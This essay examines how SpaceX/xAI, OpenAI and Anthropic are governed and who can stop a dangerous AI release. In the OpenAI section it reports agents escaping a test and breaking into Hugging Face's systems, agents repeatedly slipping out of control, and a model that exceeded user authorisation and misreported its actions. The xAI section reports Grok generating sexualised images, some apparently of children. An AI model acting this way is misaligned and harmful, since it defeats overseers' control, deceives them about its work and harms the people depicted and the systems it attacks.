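Delaware responded in March 2025 by making its own law friendlier to controlling shareholders. Its courts had closely reviewed deals between a company and its controller unless both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved them. For most deals, either approval is now enough to avoid that review. Renta reports that the state's governor, urging legislators to pass the changes, said it was "really important we get it right for Elon Musk", although Tesla had already left the state. Delaware is still stricter than Texas. It sets no minimum stake for a derivative suit and prohibits forced arbitration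 of shareholders' claims, so a developer incorporated there could not simply copy SpaceX's bylaws.

Another change, Nasdaq's new 15-day rule, made SpaceX eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index by early July, and so for automatic buying by index funds. Whitehead argues that this weakens active fund managers, who might otherwise have demanded better terms before buying. The effect is probably real but not decisive, because SpaceX sold its IPO shares before any index fund had to buy. Ann Lipton, a law professor, gave Reuters another explanation for the demand, saying that a manager who avoids SpaceX will look bad compared with the market if the shares soar.

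### The case for these changes

Supporters say that lighter rules persuade more companies to list. The number of companies listed in the US has roughly halved since the late 1990s. A private SpaceX would have had to tell the public very little about Grok, and even Renta agrees that it is better for large companies to go public than to operate in secrecy. This is the best argument for people who own no shares, since published information is the part of a listing they can use. But SpaceX badly needed capital for rockets and data centres, so it might well have listed on ordinary terms. Meta and Alphabet listed without limiting lawsuits in this way.

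The argument about abusive lawsuits also has some merit. When a company settles a class action over misleading statements, its current shareholders pay much of the compensation to people who bought earlier, and lawyers take a large share. It also seems odd that the owner of nine Tesla shares could overturn a pay package that most voting shareholders had approved. But a 3% threshold stops good suits as well as bad ones. The pension funds' suit against Boeing's directors put a director with safety expertise on the board, and those funds would almost certainly have failed to meet the threshold.

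Defenders of founder control can point to SpaceX. Its first three rockets failed to reach orbit, and it spent years trying to land and reuse boosters when many in the industry doubted this would pay. Impatient shareholders might have stopped both efforts. SpaceX told investors that Musk remains "a driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success".

That is good evidence about his judgement of rockets, but it says much less about how he weighs risks to other people. Musk can't be removed from SpaceX, although in July 2025 he said he wanted enough power at Tesla to keep it on course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

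### Grok before the listing

xAI's safety record was poor while it was private. In May 2024 it made the same promises in Seoul as Google. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, which covered only future models, and missed its own three-month deadline for a final version. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published both documents that August.

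The final framework set some numerical limits, which are easier to check than a vague promise, but at least one was very weak. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, xAI would accept any model that lied less than half the time.

Also in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update.

A more harmful failure followed in late December 2025, when X made it easy for users to have Grok edit other people's photographs. Many used it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January xAI restricted image-making on X to paying users, but the abuse continued. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain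 and California opened investigations. In mid-January xAI said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

Foreseeing this took no unusual technical insight. Grok already had a "Spicy" mode that could produce sexual content, and "nudify" apps had shown for years how people use such tools. A serious review before release would probably have caught the problem.

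### What investors learned, and what has happened since

Preparing to list did force SpaceX to disclose some of this to investors. It described allegations that people had used its AI to make nonconsensual sexual images and "content representing children in sexualized contexts". It also listed an Irish privacy inquiry, a US inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children, and class actions over the images. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. It is unclear how much of that relates to Grok, but even the full amount would be about 0.03% of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion value at the offer price.

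These disclosures came months after the scandal, and most of the facts were already public. They describe the images mainly as a source of lawsuits, fines and bad publicity, as securities law encourages. The law did not require SpaceX to explain who had approved the image tool or what tests it had passed. That information would have been much more useful to the public in judging whether a similar scandal might happen again.

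Merging xAI into a larger company could encourage some caution. SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into Grok, as had already happened. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters could not establish whether a ban might apply to all of SpaceX or only to xAI. If a ban could extend to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, which needs governments' permission to operate, Musk would have much more to lose from another scandal.

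SpaceX had been public for only about six months by December 2026, too short a time to judge whether the listing had changed how xAI handles safety. Its first annual report as a listed company is not due until 2027, and its managers do not have to report on financial controls until the second one. The main restrictions on Grok's image tool came in January, before the listing, while regulators were threatening action.

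The first big test of shareholders' remaining rights may be a merger of SpaceX and Tesla rather than a dispute over AI safety. Musk has called a merger a "good idea", and SpaceX's board has formed a special committee to consider one, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla's own committee is studying closer ties. Musk owns a larger fraction of SpaceX than of Tesla, so he would gain from terms that favoured SpaceX, and Tesla's other shareholders would bear much of the cost. Like SpaceX, Tesla is now a Texas company and lets only large shareholders sue.

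## OpenAI: control by a non-profit

OpenAI's directors, unlike SpaceX's, could dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking any investor, and they did so in November 2023. Four days later he was back in the job, and most of the directors were leaving the board.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls the company. Two state attorneys general negotiated new terms for that control in 2025, and a series of incidents in 2026 tested them.

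### A charity with a company inside it

Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A non-profit has no shareholders, so nobody could sue its directors for making too little profit. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

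By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) describes their solution, a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped the returns they could earn. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get everything above the cap. Under the operating agreement, the subsidiary's duty to the mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

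The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the board's directors owed a duty to the mission and none to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

### 17 to 21 November 2023

Three of the six members of OpenAI's board were insiders: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

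On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*). They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

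On Saturday staff and investors demanded an explanation, but the directors gave them nothing specific. The chief operating officer told employees that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. Toner reportedly told executives that even destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her reading of the charter was defensible but unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

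Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and that night the directors hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many signatories admired Altman, but they also had money at stake. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale.

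Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not get his board seat back until it ended.

### Two accounts of the dismissal

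The new board commissioned the investigation from the law firm WilmerHale, which finished it in March 2024. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision to remove Altman. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation.

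In a podcast that May, Toner said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which the independent directors heard about from an employee, fits her account. In October 2025 Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

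The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. WilmerHale's finding makes it unlikely that the directors had discovered a frightening new model, as people speculated at the time. But part-time directors learn about a laboratory's safety work mostly from its managers. If Toner's account is accurate, the directors could not oversee safety while Altman ran the company, even though no particular product was in dispute.

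### Why the directors lost

Nobody seriously doubted the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman. They lost because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, and because its employees could leave. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same systems inside a listed company with ordinary duties to its shareholders, and the directors would have had little left to control. So even directors who cared only about the mission would have found the threat to leave hard to resist.

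According to a Harvard law paper covered by Fortune (2026), the directors hurt investors and also set back their own cause. Altman kept his job, while the directors and several of the researchers most concerned about safety left. This account is fair, although some of those researchers might have left anyway.

This case does not show that a non-profit board must always lose such a fight. These directors had prepared badly. They had no successor whom the staff would accept, did not warn their most important partner, and would not say in public what Altman had done. A board with evidence it could publish might have kept more of the staff on its side. In return for giving way, the directors also got Altman to accept an investigation and new directors he had not simply picked. Still, any future board would face the same basic problem, and employees' shares are now worth far more than in 2023.

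### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. Investors wanted a conventional company without capped returns, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could withhold at least $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Former employees and legal scholars objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control.

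The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns, and the Foundation received 26% of it. A stake of that size would not normally bring control, but the Foundation also holds a special class of shares that lets it choose the directors. It agreed to these conditions, among others, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a parallel agreement with Delaware:

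- The Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model, or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
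- The committee's chair does not sit on the commercial board but may attend its meetings and see its papers. Within a year, a second person was to sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

The rule about considering only the mission is the most unusual of these, because a public benefit corporation's directors normally weigh shareholders' returns as well. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company could knowingly approve the release in the earlier worked example, which would earn $10 billion but do more expected harm than that to others. OpenAI's directors could not approve it if they believed the figures, because they would have to weigh the expected harm and ignore the company's profit. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise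 the opposition, named this rule and the committee's powers as the two "silver linings" of the deal, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

The rule has less effect on directors who believe that releasing powerful AI quickly is good for humanity. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A director who agrees with them can vote for an early release and sincerely say that the mission required it.

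The wording of the mission therefore matters more than it used to. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 described the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity", without any need to make a financial return. OpenAI removed both "safely" and the words about financial return from its filing for 2024, which it made just after the restructuring. The legal effect is probably small, because a tax form is not the company's charter, and Delaware's attorney general describes the mission as including "safe development". But the shorter version would make it easier for a director to argue that speed serves the mission.

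### Who decides a release

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling very capable AI, both resigned. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The committee first included Altman and several executives who reported to him, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). That September OpenAI replaced it with a committee of four outside directors: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; D'Angelo; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

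A new model now passes through three stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The committee can review that decision and reverse it.

OpenAI's committee comes closer than anything at Alphabet to the independent veto that DeepMind's founders wanted. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit covers all safety problems, "not just" existential ones, so it could stop a chatbot that harms users' mental health as well as a model that helps someone build a weapon.

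It is unclear how the third stage works in practice. California's memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. A committee short of time will slow releases down if each one needs its approval, but will let models through if it has only a veto.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in October 2025, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence has appeared since. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony was reported by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring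 and now monitors it, so it has little reason to flatter the company. Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long, and short delays to routine products would be much weaker evidence of control than a long delay to a flagship model.

### The same people on both boards

Until September 2026 every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the commercial company. This largely defeated the Foundation's right to remove the company's directors, because after a reckless decision by the commercial board, the people able to dismiss its members would mostly have been the members themselves. Three of the committee's four original members also sat on both boards, so they were reviewing the decisions of a company they helped to run.

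Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreed remedy is an annual training course on their separate duties, which the commercial company's compliance officer helps teach. Not For Private Gain adds that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards while running companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

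The Foundation has a financial interest of its own. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, which it intends to spend on charitable work. In the worked example, 26% of the $10 billion profit would give it $2.6 billion for medical research or other good causes. The commercial company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety, so they may not weigh shareholders' returns, including the Foundation's. But they could easily persuade themselves that money for curing diseases is part of benefiting humanity.

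Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 strengthened the committee. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He sits on the Foundation's board and the committee, but attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

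Very few companies would appoint someone who says this in public. Christiano understands the technology well enough to question what managers tell him, which most of the 2023 directors could not do. But he and Kolter cannot remove anyone by themselves, because the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board.

The committee also seems to lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. California's memorandum entitles the Foundation to use the company's employees and technology for free, but employees who helped with oversight would be checking the company that their careers and shares depend on.

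### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its largest training runs for longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model, and stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with limits on its hacking abilities.

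OpenAI also temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that involve external tools that month (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had gone beyond what users authorised and had not always reported its actions accurately. Giving up a finished flagship product in the week of a sales event was costly, and the decision is probably the best evidence that safety concerns can prevail inside OpenAI.

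The public evidence suggests that management made these decisions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained why the company had shelved the model. OpenAI's own history of the summer's pauses, *Path to Astra* (2026), does not mention the committee, the Foundation or either board. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but that role comes after the event.

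The committee may have done more in private. The delays Kolter described became public only because he testified in court. Managers who expect the committee to refuse a model may also withdraw it before the committee asks them to. Christiano joined the committee less than three weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders cannot tell whether his arrival affected that decision.

Management was also under heavy outside pressure. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, and said this supported its commitments under a voluntary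 accord with the White House (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Non-profit control was not necessary for such a delay, since Meta says it also held back a model in 2026 over safety and security concerns.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in how the attorneys general defined the committee's job. They described its power to halt a release most precisely, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before anyone had proposed to release the experimental model among them. The memorandum does cover "model development" as well as deployment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers told the committee about earlier signs of trouble, which dated back to May.

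OpenAI's written rules were out of date too. It had not updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe, since April 2025. The framework did not specify what safeguards a model at the critical level would need. OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it rated Astra critical. Not For Private Gain describes the new safeguards as "improvised at the moment of need".

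In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law. The state can penalise OpenAI for breaking this one. It mostly covers models released to the public, whereas the older framework also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI appears to have reduced its legal exposure by promising less in the newer document.

### Musk's suit and California's

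If the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, someone would have to take them to court. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken the promise to run it as a charity. OpenAI replied that Musk had once supported a for-profit structure, provided he controlled it, and that he now owned a competitor. The case reached trial in 2026 and failed because Musk had brought it too late.

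The claim failed on time limits, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. It does show that private enforcement is hard, because a donor may not realise for years that a charity is drifting from its purpose, and by then the deadline to sue may have passed. The case still benefited the public by producing testimony that OpenAI had no duty to publish, from Sutskever about the 2023 dismissal and from Kolter about the committee.

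In practice, enforcement therefore falls to the attorneys general. California can ask a San Francisco court to enforce its memorandum, hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes, and meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter. No shareholder of Boeing or Meta has comparable access. But attorneys general are elected politicians with small staffs and many other duties. The memorandum also requires that California be notified of a change of control, but gives it no explicit right to veto one.

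On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the commercial company over the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has found, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

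Bonta's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws that would apply equally to a company that no non-profit controls. He wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the injunction he wants matters far more because it could change how OpenAI tests its models. A year after negotiating special conditions to keep OpenAI safe, California's attorney general alleged that the company had endangered the public.

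### The postponed listing

Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI on safety grounds. At the time, investors were also offering less money than the company had hoped. There is no public sign that the Foundation's board or the committee asked him to wait.

The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a listing. It would still choose the directors through its special shares, and the company generally could not give other shareholders a vote on directors without the Foundation's written approval. But the Foundation's board could give that approval or give up the special shares, and most of its members also run the company that would be selling the stock. The committee's approval right depends on a contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive a listing.

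If OpenAI went public, its share price would react daily to any delay, which could make it harder to shelve another model like GPT-6.1 Astra. But companies normally have to publish their most important contracts when they go public, so OpenAI would probably have to publish its contract with the committee. The public could then read for the first time how far the power to stop a release extends.

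## Anthropic: a listed company whose board majority is chosen by a trust

Anthropic is already testing whether a body devoted to a company's mission can keep control after a stock-market listing, which OpenAI has yet to do. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, trustees with no financial stake in it kept the right to elect most of its directors, and its seven co-founders took a majority of nearly all the other votes.

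The trust's power to choose most of the board strongly protects managers who want to hold back a dangerous model, because ordinary shareholders cannot vote them out for it. The trustees have much less power over managers who want to release one.

### The duty to balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

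The duty makes the most difference when profit and the public interest plainly conflict. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing him would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that objection against the price.

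Delaware also gives these directors wide protection. A court must accept the balance they strike if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares is not in itself a conflict. Directors who get the balance wrong will rarely pay damages, because since 2020 the law has not treated such a mistake as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise.

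In the earlier worked example, a release would earn the company $10 billion and do $50 billion of expected harm to other people. Anthropic's directors could certainly refuse the release, and they could probably also approve it. One director might argue that a rival would release a similar model within weeks, and another that customers would gain more than society lost. A judge would probably accept that a sensible person could hold either view. OpenAI's directors have less freedom because they are allowed to consider only the mission when they decide safety questions.

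### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders with a minimum stake can ask a court to enforce the balancing duty. The minimum is 2% of the shares at a private company, and 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, at a listed one. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, going public cut the minimum from about $30 billion to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares, which made these suits far easier to bring. SpaceX's shareholders need a stake worth about $53 billion to sue its directors on the company's behalf.

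Shareholders can also combine their stakes, so 200 people who each owned $10,000 of Anthropic stock could sue if they thought the company was neglecting the public. A hedge fund could sue if it thought Anthropic was giving up too much profit. Both would face the same protective standard, and realistically could win at most an order to change course.

People whom Anthropic harms cannot sue under this law unless they also own enough shares. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the company's conduct or its public benefit.

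The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company chooses the standards it measures itself by and needs no outside audit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. The public benefit corporations listed before Anthropic offer few precedents because they were much smaller businesses, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade.

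A public benefit corporation can become an ordinary one if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve, unless its charter sets a higher bar. Musk's xAI dropped the status while it was private. At Anthropic, such a change would depend on who controls the board and the votes.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company has five classes of stock, and only Class A is for sale to the public. The table combines descriptions from thezvi and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

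| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects the trust's directors | None |
| N | Google, Amazon, a public benefit fund | Generally none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain special matters | None |

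If Founder LLC voted for a merger and all Class A votes went against it, the merger would pass by 50.1% to 49.9%. In practice the founders would win more easily, because they own Class A shares too. Each founder's own shares carry 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so with the LLC's votes the seven have about 61%. All other shareholders have about 39%, including around 6% or 7% held by people who bought shares in the IPO.

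The founders' 50.1% does not shrink if Anthropic issues more shares. It also does not depend on how many shares they own, so they could apparently sell all their shares and keep it. Under Meta's present share structure, Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold half his stake.

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four can decide how it votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. If the members deadlock, for example because one has left and the other six split evenly, Founder LLC must vote its share in proportion to everyone else's votes, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). If other shareholders favoured a proposal by 60 to 40, Founder LLC would split its vote the same way. Outside investors could then decide the result, but only while the founders were deadlocked.

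Google and Amazon, Anthropic's most important suppliers, have invested billions in it but hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. They can influence Anthropic in other ways, because it has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's. Similarly, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it did a great deal to defeat the directors who dismissed Altman.

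### Seven seats on the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, is meant to have five trustees, who cannot own a stake in the company. The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, but one of those seats comes with a condition.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the directors are chosen. The trust fills three seats by itself. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders have enough votes to decide who gets them. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control that committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who is Anthropic's president and board chair, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

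The trust therefore elects a majority of directors only if the committee accepts one of the trustees' choices. If the trust's three directors and the founders' three disagree, the seventh director decides. The trustees therefore cannot be sure of winning a vote that the founders care about, although someone whom both sides accept may well be fair-minded, and giving a neutral director the deciding vote is a reasonable way to settle disputes.

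The trust took a long time to gain even this much influence. Its appointees first became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. By October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for a time the trust's directors could not have outvoted him.

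### A share missing from the first draft

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and announced this the same day (Anthropic, 2026). A company that files confidentially must publish all its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic released seven versions on 26 October, so outsiders could compare them.

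Legal 500 found that the first draft had no founder share. The trust would have elected most of the board, and Class A shareholders would have voted on everything else. The founders own only about 22% of the Class A shares because they split their holdings roughly evenly and raised a great deal of money from others. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites the even split as one reason they needed extra votes. Without the founder share, outside investors could have chosen three directors and rejected a merger or a change to the charter.

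Anthropic added the share in a later draft. The trust kept its Class T share, but the founders took the powers that outside investors would have had. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on the draft that The Straits Times carried in September, quotes the company's justification that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The effect on safety depends on whether the founders or investors would choose better directors for those three seats. Fund managers might have pressed for faster releases, and most have spent much less time than the founders thinking about catastrophic risk. But investors would probably have chosen some directors who didn't work for the founders or owe their seats to them. The trustees now face one organised group with a majority of the votes, where they might have faced thousands of investors who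 seldom agree.

### Holding back a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn it billions, but its tests suggest the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Management would make the first decision on whether to release it.

If Dario Amodei and his colleagues decide to withhold the model, hardly anyone can force them to release it. Outside shareholders cannot win a vote, and the law leaves such decisions to the board anyway. They could sue over the balancing duty, but would almost certainly lose. They would also struggle to claim that Anthropic had misled them, because it warned in its prospectus that it might make decisions against investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times reports. A board majority could order the release, but if the founders' three directors backed management, the trust's three directors and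 the seventh director would all have to vote for it.

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in April 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking abilities. The company was still private then, but nothing in its new structure would stop it from restricting access to a model again.

Anthropic can also afford to delay a product. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the IPO raised about $80 billion more. Its cloud contracts come to about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year on average, so the money would cover at least three years of those bills even with no revenue. thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would shorten that period, but the company could still survive a long delay to one product. The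 money raised by listing may have made caution easier.

If management wanted to release the model and the trustees thought it too dangerous, the trustees could not veto the release or give orders to Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust can replace three directors, but the new directors would owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the trustees could not tell them how to vote.

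The board could stop the release with four votes out of seven, and could dismiss Amodei if he refused to comply. The trust's three directors would need one more vote, from either the seventh director or one of the founders' choices. They would also need to hear about the problem in time. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on a release.

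The board has a safety and risk committee that could examine the test results and recommend a delay. Under Delaware law, a board committee normally has only the powers the board gives it, and the full board can take them back. The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are more secure because OpenAI agreed on them with two attorneys general. Anthropic has made no comparable agreement with a public authority.

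The other 39% of shareholders could do even less than the trustees. A group with $2 million of stock could ask a court to block the release, but directors who had read and discussed the test results would have a strong defence.

### How the founders could overrule the trust

If four directors did stop a release, the founders would still have ways to respond. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Class E shares exist partly for this purpose, and give employees votes on special matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares each has pledged to charity.

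At OpenAI in 2023, employees overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote in a similar dispute. A vote is more orderly, and it gives most influence to staff who have promised to give money away. But those employees work for the founders, and the charities they care about would also gain from a higher share price. The trustees know that they could lose their powers if they oppose the founders too strongly.

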